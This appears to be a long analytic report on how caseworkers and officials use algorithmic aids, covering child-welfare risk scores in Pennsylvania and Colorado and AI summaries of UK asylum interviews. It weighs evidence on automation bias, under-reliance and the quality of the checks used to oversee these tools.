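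A smaller gap does not prove that staff made better decisions. Cheng and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, while staff were right for 46.5%. With the better data, staff came out ahead, at 50.4% to the tool's 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any firm conclusion about which was more accurate. The measure of accuracy is also doubtful, because it counts an investigation as correct if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the family again, and the investigation itself can affect whether these things happen.

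The fault may also have contributed to the racial pattern. Cheng and Chouldechova found that reports about white children were more likely to display scores that were too high. At the same displayed score, staff investigated Black children more often, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the score was too high or too low. A randomised trial can better isolate a risk score's effect on such disparities. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in Colorado, found that access to a risk score reduced these disparities among low-risk children.

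### Screeners who have never worked without a score

De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether newer staff would do as well as those who had learned to assess families before the tool arrived. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool's introduction, with 16 junior screeners, who had started afterward. Another 49 people were temporary staff or handled too few reports to count as either.

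Junior screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely than senior screeners' did. For otherwise similar reports, each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points with a senior screener and 1.1 with a junior one. Between scores of 1 and 20, this adds up to about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Senior screeners also sent more reports for investigation at almost every score. They may have been more cautious, or supervisors may have given them harder cases in ways the data do not show.

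But the juniors were just as good at compensating for wrong scores. Reports without the mandatory label were more likely to be investigated when their score was too low than when the same score was correct, by about 14 percentage points with senior screeners and 15 with junior ones. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can learn to look beyond a score even if they have never worked without one.

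This finding may not hold in an office where nobody has done the job without the tool. The data record the final decision, which a supervisor made, so an experienced supervisor could have corrected a junior screener's mistake. Junior screeners also sat close to senior colleagues, and staff often discussed difficult reports across their desks. By 2021, four of the nine screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without the tool, but three of the four supervisors had.

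## Colorado: reading the report first and the risk score second

After Allegheny County adopted its tool, every screener worked with a risk score, so researchers had no comparison group deciding on similar reports from the records alone. The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills created one in one of Colorado's largest counties. In their randomised trial, described in *Better Together?*, every team heard the new report first, and some then saw a score.

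### How the teams worked

In this county, a team decides on most reports the weekday morning after they arrive. During the trial, three or four teams of about five people met each morning, and about 170 workers took part in total. One member looked up the family's history in one database at a time while another typed the main points into a shared document, and someone read the full account of the call aloud. A team member, usually the supervisor, then opened the tool, and the team discussed the report until everyone agreed on whether to investigate.

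Like Allegheny's tool, this one gave each child a score from 1 to 20, but it predicted only whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years. The chance of placement was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Most of the tool's predictive power came from the household's earlier contact with child protection. Staff knew that the tool used nothing from the new report. They could also look up nearly all the information behind the score themselves, so it mainly saved them the work of adding up a long history.

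The law sometimes determined whether teams investigated, regardless of the score. They had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history, and they could not investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation did not amount to abuse or neglect.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. For each household, software decided at random whether the team could see a risk score. Families who were reported again were supposed to stay in the same group. The group with scores contained 2,583 children and the comparison group 2,098. Teams that had a score wrote it down in at least 73% of cases, although they faced no penalty for ignoring it.

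### Fewer injuries, but no more investigations

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit that other researchers had linked to maltreatment, including injuries, urgent admissions and emergency visits that better care at home might have prevented. They started counting 30 days after the first report, because an investigation can itself lead to a medical visit. They then put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index".

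| | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 (21%) | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions per 100 children | 54.3 | −6.9 (13%) | 0.112 |
| Substance-related visits per 100 children | 7.9 | −3.4 (44%) | 0.063 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60%) | 0.004 |

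(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

The 21% fall in injury admissions amounts to about 88 fewer admissions among the 2,583 children. The children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial averaged only 0.46 standard deviations more harm than the rest, so the estimated effect of 0.05 standard deviations is about a ninth of that gap.

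Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they had a score. They also did not shift their investigations toward children with high scores, since the investigation rate was nearly the same at every score in both groups. If the benefit came from the teams' decisions at all, it must have come from choosing different children among those with similar scores.

Two findings suggest that the scores improved the teams' decisions. Among children whose reports the teams closed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with scores. The county had not investigated any of these children, so the difference is most likely because the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited in that group, compared with 6% in the group without scores. The investigators did not normally know the score, so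 it probably did not make them look harder.

The teams' meeting notes give a clue to what changed. When teams had a score, their notes mentioned siblings or custody for 63% of children, compared with 59% without one. They used timing words, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", for 69%, compared with 65%. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's past, which left the team more time to consider what had changed since then.

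That is possible, but the differences are small, and the researchers chose the word lists themselves. A model trained on the topics in the notes was only slightly better than chance at telling which reports had come with a score. A team might also write "prior" more often to explain the score to itself, without thinking any harder about the call.

### What teams missed when they had only the records

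The comparison teams came from the same staff, searched the same databases and heard the same kind of call read aloud. They saw no risk score, so no machine output could have biased them. More of the children in their group later went to hospital with injuries than in the group whose teams saw the score, which suggests that reading the records was not enough to reach a good decision.

The clearest example is the children who scored 20, the top of the scale. In the comparison group, the software calculated this score but did not display it. When teams closed reports on these children without seeing the score, the children's later harm averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. When teams saw the score and still closed the report, later harm averaged about 0.1 standard deviations above the mean. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it suggests that teams without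 a score had overlooked some children in serious danger whose histories were already in the databases.

The teams made these mistakes without seeing the score, so they were ordinary human errors rather than automation bias. The safeguard tends not to account for such errors. When an agency asks caseworkers to check a score against their own reading of the file, it assumes that their reading is a good standard. In this county, their reading was good enough to keep most children safe, but the hidden score contained information that the teams had failed to extract from the same records.

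Almost all of the improvement was in complicated reports. In about half the sample, the team's notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear". The score reduced harm by about 0.1 standard deviations for these children and had no measurable effect on the others. The pattern was similar for reports that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. This fits the idea that teams struggle to put together a long, disorganised history in a few minutes.

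It is less certain that the number itself helped. Seeing any score might have reminded a team to think about the family's past. For 11% of the children in the group with scores, workers tried to open the tool but it was temporarily unavailable, and these children did no better than the comparison group. That is some evidence that checking alone was not enough, but the group is small and was not randomly selected. A better test would show some teams a prompt to review the family's history without a score.

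### How firm is the result?

The main result is only just statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.046. A slightly different set of children could have pushed it above 0.05, and the p-value for the fall in injuries is already above that threshold. Grimon and Mills listed the six kinds of hospital visit before the trial but did not say how they would combine them. They later tried several methods, and all of them pointed to less harm, with p-values between 0.045 and 0.100. The simplest method, which counts each relevant visit once, gave the weakest result.

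The most impressive figure, the 60% reduction in extreme harm, was not part of the original plan and depends on very few children. The worst 1% of the sample is about 47 children, and the published percentages imply that roughly 31 were in the comparison group and 16 in the group with scores. These children could account for most of the overall result, because some of them had a harm index more than 20 standard deviations above the mean. A hotline is meant to prevent the worst cases, so a real reduction would be good news, but a handful of unusual families could have produced the same pattern.

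The randomisation also went wrong twice. At first, the software overwrote some households' assignments, so the researchers had to drop 238 children. An attempted repair in March 2021 created a problem for children whose records listed no mother. The software assigned each sibling separately and gave the whole family a score if any of them was in the group with scores. A family with three children therefore had a 1 in 8 chance of ending up in the comparison group, instead of 1 in 2. The researchers adjusted for family size. During the trial, 80 children also moved from the comparison group to the group with scores. Under the least favourable assumption about those 80, the p-value for the harm index rises to 0.101.

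A previous draft reported a highly significant reduction in the health gaps between groups of children, such as those between girls and boys. Grimon and Mills have since traced this result to a problem with a statistical command, and the reductions are no longer distinguishable from zero. The trial also found that teams without access to the score were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than other children with similar scores, and that access to the score almost eliminated this gap. This finding needs caution because only 170 children in the trial were Black, and splitting them by risk and by access to the score leaves as few as 23 in a group.

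The score more likely than not helped these teams, since every hospital measure moved in the same direction and the data came from outside the agency. The size of the benefit is very uncertain. The score had no detectable effect on how often people reported the children again or the county removed them from home, although the trial was too small to detect a moderate change in removals.

### The group that nobody tested

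| | Team reads the records | Team doesn't read the records |
|---|---|---|
| Team sees a score | Tested | Not tested |
| Team sees no score | Tested | Not tested |

The trial measured the effect of giving a score to teams that had read the file. It had no comparison group of teams that saw the score, and perhaps a one-line allegation, without opening the file, so we can't attribute the good results to the reading. Such a group would be hard to justify when a child might be in danger, and state law would probably have ruled it out.

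Grimon and Mills estimated how the tool would have performed without a team. They ranked the children in the comparison group by their hidden scores and supposed that the county investigated the top 30%. The teams had investigated some children outside that 30%. Grimon and Mills could not know what would have happened to these children without an investigation, so they assumed no extra harm, which favors the tool. Under realistic assumptions about how much good an investigation does, teams with a score still did about as well as the tool alone, or slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

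This gives some reason to keep people involved, but it describes full automation. Nobody knows how children would fare if the worker on their case skimmed the file and relied on the score.

The researchers also did not plant any wrong scores, so the trial can't show how many errors the teams would have caught. The flat investigation rate is indirect evidence that the teams did not simply follow the score. They also had an obvious reason to look beyond it, since everyone knew the tool had no information about the call.

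### Douglas County: deciding before the score appears

Teams in the trial saw the score after hearing the report but before deciding what to do. In Douglas County, also in Colorado, teams discussed the report and reached a provisional decision before opening the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed these teams' discussions. The county filmed 52 meetings soon after it introduced the tool, and the researchers could transcribe 41, covering 207 reports.

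A team spent about 12 minutes on a report. It spent around 3 minutes going through the parents' criminal records and the children's earlier contact with the agency, 4½ reading the new report, and almost 3 discussing it. Teams with access to the score then looked it up and were supposed to take it into account in their final decision.

They changed their minds in two cases after seeing the score. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one member pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team was going to close a report of sexual abuse because the agency was already dealing with an earlier report about the same child. After seeing a score of 20, one worker no longer felt comfortable with that decision, contacted the colleagues handling the earlier report,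 and proposed combining the two.

Both changes were toward investigating. The transcripts contain no case in which a team meant to investigate a report but closed it because of a low score. So nothing like Molly's mistake in Snow's example occurred in these meetings.

The share of decisions that these two changes represent depends on how many reports had a score. The county had randomly assigned teams to work with or without the score, and Eiermann and colleagues say only that a subset of the 207 reports had one. They tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no relationship. If the scores were fairly evenly spread, the margin of error on that result would fit about 100 reports. If that rough guess is right, the score changed about 2% of decisions.

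### Accepting agreement and explaining away disagreement

The teams' response to a score depended on whether it supported their decision. If they had decided to close a report and the score was low, someone might remark that this made sense, and they moved on. The researchers never saw a team question a score that it agreed with. Scores near the middle, such as an 8 or a 12, which one worker called "useless", frustrated people because they had to choose between two options and these scores favored neither.

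When a score contradicted the decision, the team usually looked for a reason the tool was wrong. Workers suggested that it gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or that it lacked information about the family's present circumstances. In one case of suspected neglect with a score of 19, a worker defended closing the report by saying that the boy was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

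Many of these explanations were reasonable. The tool did not use the new report, and a family may already have a social worker when the next call comes in. In four cases, teams closed reports because the family was already getting that kind of help.

Other explanations were wrong because the tool did not use criminal records. Workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, and one thought a score was probably low because the only thing on file was a drunk driving charge. The staff had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials or did not know which records the score came from. A team that misunderstands the tool can dismiss its score for a mistaken reason that sounds like professional judgment.

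As in Allegheny, teams liked to guess the score before they looked at it. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, asked whether the family had much history, and stuck with 8. The worker treated the difference as the tool's mistake and did not pursue it further.

The evidence is too weak to call all this under-reliance, because Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children and so can't say whether the score was right about the boy without much soap. The teams also knew that researchers were filming them and might have wanted to appear independent. But a team that checks only the scores it disagrees with will gain little from even a very good tool. It will miss the errors it shares with the tool, because it stops discussing a case once the score matches its view, and it will rarely discover its own mistakes.

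The filmed meetings were part of a larger trial in Douglas County, whose results Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published in 2025. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones, which matches the direction of the two changes in the filmed meetings. Grimon and Mills report that an earlier draft also found that access to the score slightly shortened discussions. The trial could not show whether children were better off, because the pandemic disrupted it and the county had randomised by team and day, so a family that was reported again might have a score one month and none the next.

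### Mornings with a score and afternoons without

Staff who pay little attention to a score in its first months might learn to use it later, or they might lose interest. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States for almost two years after it introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limit in the county's computer system, morning teams could see the score and afternoon teams could not. Each team had an hour to review up to four reports.

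Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and to assign more of the remaining ones to a less intrusive track. They found no increase in investigations of high-risk families. The effects were small and mostly came in the early months. Teams opened the score more and more often over time, so a drop in use does not explain why the effects faded.

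This has at least two possible explanations. Staff may have learned from the score which histories were less serious than they seemed, and applied this to every report, including those in the afternoon. The difference between the sessions would then shrink because everyone had improved. Or staff may have got into the habit of opening the score without letting it influence them, as the Douglas teams did from the start. The data would look the same either way, although the first would be a success and the second a failure. The tool might also have become less accurate as families' circumstances changed after the pandemic.

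The evidence is much weaker than a randomised trial would provide. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. The sessions evidently differed in other ways, such as who had made the reports. The researchers could not check whether the sessions had differed as much before the tool arrived, because the time stamps from then were unreliable.

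The researchers' results also depend on which reports they compare. When supervisors opened the score, teams were about 9 percentage points less likely to investigate a low-risk report, but supervisors chose when to open it. When the researchers compared all reports that had a score available with the rest, the drop for low-risk reports was about 4 points and could have been due to chance. In the same comparison, teams seemed to investigate high-risk reports about 5 points more often, which does not fit the paper's main conclusion. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the trial by Grimon and Mills, so she has a stake in how such tools perform.

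One result resembles what happened in Douglas County. The screen showed the score with a colour, and reports just above the line between orange and red were more likely to lead to an investigation than those just below it, though their underlying risk was almost the same. The researchers found no such jump at most of the other lines. People may respond to a label at the extreme end of a scale and ignore the others. However, the researchers tested four lines and two outcomes, and the investigation rate unexpectedly fell at one line, so some of these changes are probably noise.

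Haim and Vaithianathan also compared human decisions with the tool's predictions. A team's decision to investigate was a poor predictor of whether the county would remove the child within two years, and the score was a better one. This is further evidence that people with records can miss patterns in them, but the comparison gives the tool an advantage because its designers built it to predict removals, whereas the teams were deciding whether an allegation met the legal standard for an investigation. If a team investigated and prevented a removal by finding the family help, its decision would count as a bad prediction.

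The authors suggest that agencies could make the score more influential by requiring an investigation of every high-risk report unless the team gives reasons for an override. They are not very worried about automation bias, because teams discuss each report together. But in Skitka's experiments, adding a second person did not reduce errors. The trial by Grimon and Mills suggests that requiring investigations would achieve little. Once teams could see the score, the children with a score of 20 whose reports they closed came to only slightly more harm than average, so the requirement would mostly have added visits to families who did not need one.

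### Practitioners who ignore the tool

Interviews help to explain why some people set such tools aside. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, spoke for about an hour each with 13 practitioners in children's services at four sites in the United States and the United Kingdom, which used or were about to use one of three tools. She also gave them invented cases and asked what they would do. Nine said that they would combine the tool's output with their own judgment and might change a decision because of it. Five described ignoring the tool, and one deferred to it. (Two people fell into two categories.)

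More than a third of the practitioners ignored the tool at least some of the time. One said she would never drop a case because of a low score. Those who ignored the tool tended to know little about it, to trust their own observations more, and to see no benefit in it. Some thought it could not use written case notes, although both AI tools did. One practitioner had visited a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. She had complained repeatedly about the out-of-date data and given up. A colleague with the same tool had joined a project to improve the data and kept using the tool.

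The only case of deference was a woman who at first said that the tool's warning flags would not guide her decision. When Snow described a child whom the tool rated as high risk but who had not worried the practitioner in person, the woman said she would investigate at once. Snow thinks this may have been ordinary caution. Nobody said they would close a case against their own judgment because of a low score.

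Thirteen people are too few to estimate how common any of this is, and two of the four sites had not yet started using their tool. What people say also differs from what they do. The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning had known that they shouldn't. Automation bias is often a failure to notice something, so people will seldom report it in an interview, whereas people who ignore a tool usually know they are doing so. Interviews will therefore make under-reliance look more common, relative to automation bias, than it is.

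One of Snow's practitioners described how a score might help at its best. If she had decided not to respond to a report and then saw a score of 20, she would not necessarily change her mind, but she would go back through the case and ask whether she was still comfortable with the decision. The usual account of the safeguard leaves out this third step, in which she returns to the file for a closer look after seeing the score. The Douglas teams mostly skipped this step or used it to collect arguments against the score.

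### Does reading first cause under-reliance?

None of these studies randomly varied whether the report or the score came first. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, both groups heard the report first, and the only difference was whether a score followed. In Douglas County, every team that saw a score had already made a provisional decision. Researchers have varied the order in experiments in other settings, but we can only infer its effect at these hotlines.

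Even so, the contrast between the two counties suggests that it may matter whether teams decide before they see the score. Children seem to have done better in the county where teams read the report, saw the score and then held their main discussion. In the other county, teams decided first, and the score changed almost nothing. People may find it harder to reconsider once they have told their colleagues what they think, especially if they have just spent 10 minutes reaching agreement. An agency that wants staff to read the records before seeing the score may therefore want them to wait until they have seen it to decide.

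But the counties differed in other ways. The Douglas recordings date from the first months of a new tool, while the other trial began later and used a different version. Eiermann and colleagues counted changes of mind, while Grimon and Mills counted hospital visits and never recorded what a team would have decided before it saw the score. Perhaps few teams in their trial changed their minds either, and a small number of better decisions produced the whole benefit.

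If deciding first does make people stubborn, the safeguard replaces one kind of error with another. In an invented example, teams without a score would decide wrongly on 100 of 1,000 reports. The score contradicts 60 of these mistakes, but also 80 of the 900 correct decisions. Teams that see the score first follow it in 48 of the 60 cases where it could correct them and 32 of the 80 where it could mislead them. Teams that decide first follow it in 6 of the 60 and 2 of the 80.

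| | Score first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without a score | 100 | 100 |
| Mistakes that the score corrects | 48 | 6 |
| Correct decisions that the score spoils | 32 | 2 |
| Mistakes that remain | 84 | 96 |

The teams that decide before seeing the risk score show almost no automation bias, but they make more mistakes overall. An agency that tested them only with seeded errors would conclude that its safeguard worked very well, because it would miss the 54 mistakes that the teams could have used the score to correct but didn't.

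With a worse tool, the ranking reverses. Suppose the score contradicts only 20 of the mistakes and 200 of the correct decisions, and the teams respond at the same rates. Teams that see the score first end up with 164 mistakes, and teams that decide first end up with 103. Staff who are reluctant to change their decisions are well protected against a bad tool, which may be part of the reason Allegheny's screeners coped fairly well while their software was faulty. The best order may therefore depend on how accurate the tool is, which an agency often doesn't know when it writes the procedure.

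To find out, a county could randomly assign teams to see the score before the report, after the report but before the discussion, or after a provisional decision. It would have to record the teams' first opinions where the order allowed, then follow the children through hospital records. Finding enough families would be very difficult. With 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills could barely detect an effect of having the score, and the effect of showing it a few minutes earlier or later is probably smaller.

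## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

Like Molly, officials who decide asylum claims have to judge what has happened to someone from a long and often confusing personal record, though they are not social workers. In 2024 the Home Office compared officials who had an AI summary of that record with officials who did not. The tool provides a shorter version of the file itself, rather than a risk score like those used at the American hotlines.

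The record is the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. A tool called Asylum Case Summarisation turns it into a short document for the official deciding the claim. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), the tool uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024.

Officials are still supposed to read the transcript. Alex Norris, the minister for asylum until July 2026, said in *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that officials must "read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant" before they decide. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critical briefing for Parliament, say that officials do not have to verify the summary against the transcript. Both statements can be true, because an official can read all 50 pages of the transcript without comparing them with the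 summary.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in the same two offices. Officials in both groups kept their own logs of the cases they handled.

| | With summaries | Without summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Officials, May to June 2024 | 60 | 15 |
| Officials, September to October 2024 | 45 | 15 |
| Cases logged | 334 | 95 |
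| Average time reviewing a transcript (implied) | 49 minutes | 72 minutes |

On average, officials with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a reduction of 32%. The Home Office did not publish the two average times, but these figures suggest about 72 minutes without a summary (23 ÷ 0.32) and 49 with one. Because the Home Office rounded its figures, the average time without a summary could be anywhere from 69 to 75 minutes.

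The comparison was small and loosely controlled. The Home Office chose the two offices because they were available, and it does not say how it decided which officials would get summaries. Each pilot's comparison group had only 15 people, so a few slow readers could have raised the average.

Technical specialists, who check the quality of casework, read every summary before the officials did. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. If the tool failed most often on long or muddled transcripts, this removed some of the slowest cases from the group with summaries but not from the comparison group. The 23-minute figure also seems to leave out the specialists' work, which would have had to include reading the transcripts to know that the summaries were complete.

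Officials mostly liked the tool. In a survey after the first pilot, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey, and all four percentages correspond to whole numbers of respondents, so the 23% is probably six people. Their doubts were not clearly a bad sign, because officials who distrust a summary have more reason to open the transcript than the 77% who said it helped them understand the case quickly.

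The designers left source links out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple. The Home Office's other asylum tool, which searches policy documents about applicants' home countries, does give references. Some officials said they saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript to find the information. These officials were presumably looking things up, so the tool may have saved more time for officials who checked the transcript less.

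### Why the pilots could not detect over-reliance

The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions. Reviewers had checked a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar share in each. None of the reasons they gave for faulting a decision concerned the tool.

The Home Office did not publish the size of this sample. Even if the reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points, assuming they upheld roughly half of the decisions. The tool could therefore have made one decision in 20 worse without the check revealing it. More detail may not emerge soon, because the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a ruling by the UK's information regulator, allowed the department to withhold requested information about the evaluation.

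A larger sample would have helped only if the reviewers could recognise the problem, and they were assessing decisions, not summaries. If an official refused a claim without mentioning that the applicant had been tortured, a careful reviewer who read the transcript would fault the decision for ignoring an important fact. But unless the reviewer also compared the summary with the transcript, they would not know that the official had missed the fact because the software left it out.

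The reviews were also not very reliable. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office's work, reports on decisions and quality checks across the asylum system. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the technical specialists' work, but in some offices they were not doing so. From April 2024 to March 2025, a period that includes the pilots, only 28% of these second checks on decisions produced a satisfactory score.

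The Home Office also interviewed 11 officials about over-reliance. None thought the summary had influenced their decisions, or that it could, since it did not replace any stage of the process. But interviews seldom reveal errors of omission, because people don't know what they have missed. A summary that helps most users understand a case probably also influences what they think of it.

The most serious problem was that specialists removed the bad summaries before any official saw them. If the 334 logged cases were the ones that remained, the specialists had taken out about 33. This was the right way to protect the applicants, but it also removed the cases that would have shown whether officials notice a wrong summary. With so few errors left, an official who never opened a transcript would have done almost as well as one who read every page. In the formula for uncaught errors, e, the machine's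 error rate, was nearly zero, so nobody can estimate c, the share of errors that officials catch.

After deciding the real claims, the Home Office could have used the 33 rejected summaries in a separate test. Officials who had not worked on these cases would have received the transcript and the faulty summary, and written a practice decision. The specialists knew what was wrong with each summary, so they could have counted how many officials found the missing fact. A second group with only the transcript would have shown how often people overlook such facts even without a summary.

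### What the checks found after the rollout

Norris said the tool became operational on 27 April 2026, but described it as "not yet fully operational" in another answer published the next day. Specialists now check a sample of the summaries instead of reading every one before an official uses it.

The results for April to July 2026 come from replies to freedom of information requests. Specialists checked 203 summaries, and 22% failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN) report *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The counts come from Illingworth's (2026) newsletter article *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, which quotes the replies.

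| Result of the first check | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 139 | 68% |
| Failed | 45 | 22% |
| Not reported as either | 19 | 9% |

The second stage of checking may explain some of the 19 summaries with no known result. Summaries that fail or that someone flags go to a second review, and 56 did. If these included all 45 failures, the other 11 had been flagged but had not failed, and they may well have come from the 19. The results of the remaining 8 would still be unknown.

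The second reviewers failed 30 of the 56 summaries they checked. The overall failure rate depends on which results count. If the second review is final and all the other summaries were acceptable, 15% of the sample failed (30 of 203). If the first check is final, the rate is 22%, or 24% with the 19 left out, or 32% if all 19 were also bad. The second reviewers passed 26 summaries that a colleague had failed or someone had questioned, so staff seem to have found it hard to agree on what makes a summary unfit.

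These percentages also don't measure how many summaries are missing facts. In a September 2026 reply that Illingworth quotes, the Home Office said a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, meaning factual accuracy. Another of the form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary omits the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score can't by itself make a summary fail.

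In a hypothetical case, an applicant says on page 9 of her transcript that the police held her for two days, and on page 34 that they returned a month later and tortured her. The summary correctly reports the detention but omits the torture. It scores well for consistency because everything in it is accurate. It scores badly for relevance, but a specialist may still find it useful for getting to know the case, and it then passes. Another specialist might fail it as "not useful", but the rule does not require this.

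Open Rights Group says that the error rate in the new results is higher than the 9% in the pilots. The difference is large enough to be worrying, but the two figures measure different things. Specialists in the pilots removed summaries for missing information, which the new rule does not treat as a failure in itself. But a summary can now fail for being unhelpful even if it contains no mistake. The pilots also took place in only two offices, whose transcripts may have been easier to summarise.

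Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of the summaries. That figure is based on an estimate that officials processed 70,000 cases in those months, and the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The low percentage does not make the failure rate unreliable. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, their results would put the rate of first-stage failures within about 6 percentage points of 22%, whether the tool produced 7,000 summaries or 70,000.

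But the sample does little to protect applicants, because officials receive nearly all the other summaries unchecked. If 15% to 22% are unfit, officials receive 1,500 to 2,200 unfit summaries in every 10,000. The safeguard against these is the official's own reading of the transcript, and the pilots did not test whether that works.

Officials can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox. According to Illingworth, they sent seven reports in four months. If they had used only 1,000 summaries in that time and 15% were unfit, they would have reported fewer than one in 20 of the bad ones. They may have noticed the others and corrected for the errors without telling anyone, as some of Allegheny's screeners did after they gave up on reporting odd scores. Applicants can't report errors because the Home Office doesn't tell them that it uses the tool or let them see the summary.

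### Does saving time mean reading less?

Ministers say that the tool saves 23 minutes and that officials still read everything. Critics see a contradiction. They and the barristers advising Open Rights Group argue that, because officials saved those minutes while reviewing transcripts, the summary saves time only if officials read less of the record.

The best reply is that a summary may replace a second reading rather than the first. The Home Office says the tool is meant to speed up "(re)familiarisation" with a case, and officials described the summary as a refresher. Someone who read a transcript carefully in March and must write the decision in June may need only a reminder of the main points.

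The published figures fit either account. In an invented example, an official without a summary spends 45 minutes reading the transcript once and another 27 minutes going back over it later.

| | No summary | Summary replaces the second reading | Summary shortens the first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Going back over it | 27 minutes | 4 minutes | 27 minutes |
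| Total | 72 minutes | 49 minutes | 49 minutes |

Officials may also have read every page once, but faster, because they already knew what the claim was about. If a transcript has 50 pages of 250 words each, an official would have to read about 255 words a minute to finish it in 49 minutes. That is fast for evidence on which someone's safety may depend, but it is possible, so the time saved doesn't prove that officials skipped anything.

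Many officials have also heard the evidence in person. Under the Home Office's "interview-decide" model, the official who interviews the applicant also decides the claim. When Tuckett's inspectorate surveyed officials in July 2025, 73% said their unit always or often worked this way. These officials come close to the strongest version of the safeguard, since they listened to the applicant before any software summarised her account. If the summary left out the torture, they would have a good chance of remembering it.

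The reply is much weaker when someone else takes over the claim. The other 27% said their unit used the model only sometimes, rarely or never. Staff turnover makes this worse, since officials left at an annual rate of 42% between April 2024 and May 2025, typically after about 11 months in the job. If an interviewer leaves before deciding a claim, the official who takes over has never met the applicant and may read the summary before anything else about the applicant. That official is then in much the same position as the Berlin students, who saw the machine's diagnosis before they opened any readings.

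Officials also forget more of an interview as time passes, so rereading the transcript becomes more like reading it for the first time. EIN reports Open Rights Group's calculation that the average time between interview and decision has risen by 29% since April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025.

Even an official who remembers the interview well may notice details in the transcript that did not seem important at the time. An applicant might say on page 12 that the police arrested her in March, and on page 38 that it was in May. The official may need to ask her about this before deciding whether to believe her. A summary that mentions only March makes her account look more consistent than it was, while one that gives both dates without the surrounding answers could make a simple mistake look like a lie.

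The Home Office could find out which kind of reading the tool replaces by recording whether each official had conducted the interview, and which pages of the transcript they opened before and after reading the summary. The reply to the critics would be convincing if all the time saved came from officials who had already read the transcript, but not if officials who were new to a case saved just as much.

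A separate objection applies even if officials read every word. Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* argues that officials put their thoughts in order by writing a summary, which lets them be confident in their decisions. An official who receives a finished summary skips that work. This is plausible, although the pilots did not record how many officials used to write their own summaries. In an earlier answer, Norris (2025) said the Home Office was also developing a tool to help officials write asylum letters. If it drafts the reasons for a decision, officials could lose another task that requires them to work through the evidence.

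### The Home Office's case, and decisions made without the tool

The Home Office defends the tool as an aid to people who remain responsible for the decision. Its spokesperson said the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department also argues that reading long transcripts puts a heavy mental load on officials, and that a summary can reduce it. A tired official may overlook a fact even when reading the full transcript.

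This argument gains some force from the poor quality of decisions before the rollout. The Home Office scores a sample of decisions on a five-point scale. Only the top two scores, for decisions with no more than minor errors, count as satisfactory. Tuckett gives these results for the year to October 2025:

| Quality of decision | Share |
|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 54% |
| Unsatisfactory, but probably the right outcome | 40% |
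| Unsatisfactory, outcome probably wrong or a serious error on an issue such as safeguarding | 6% |

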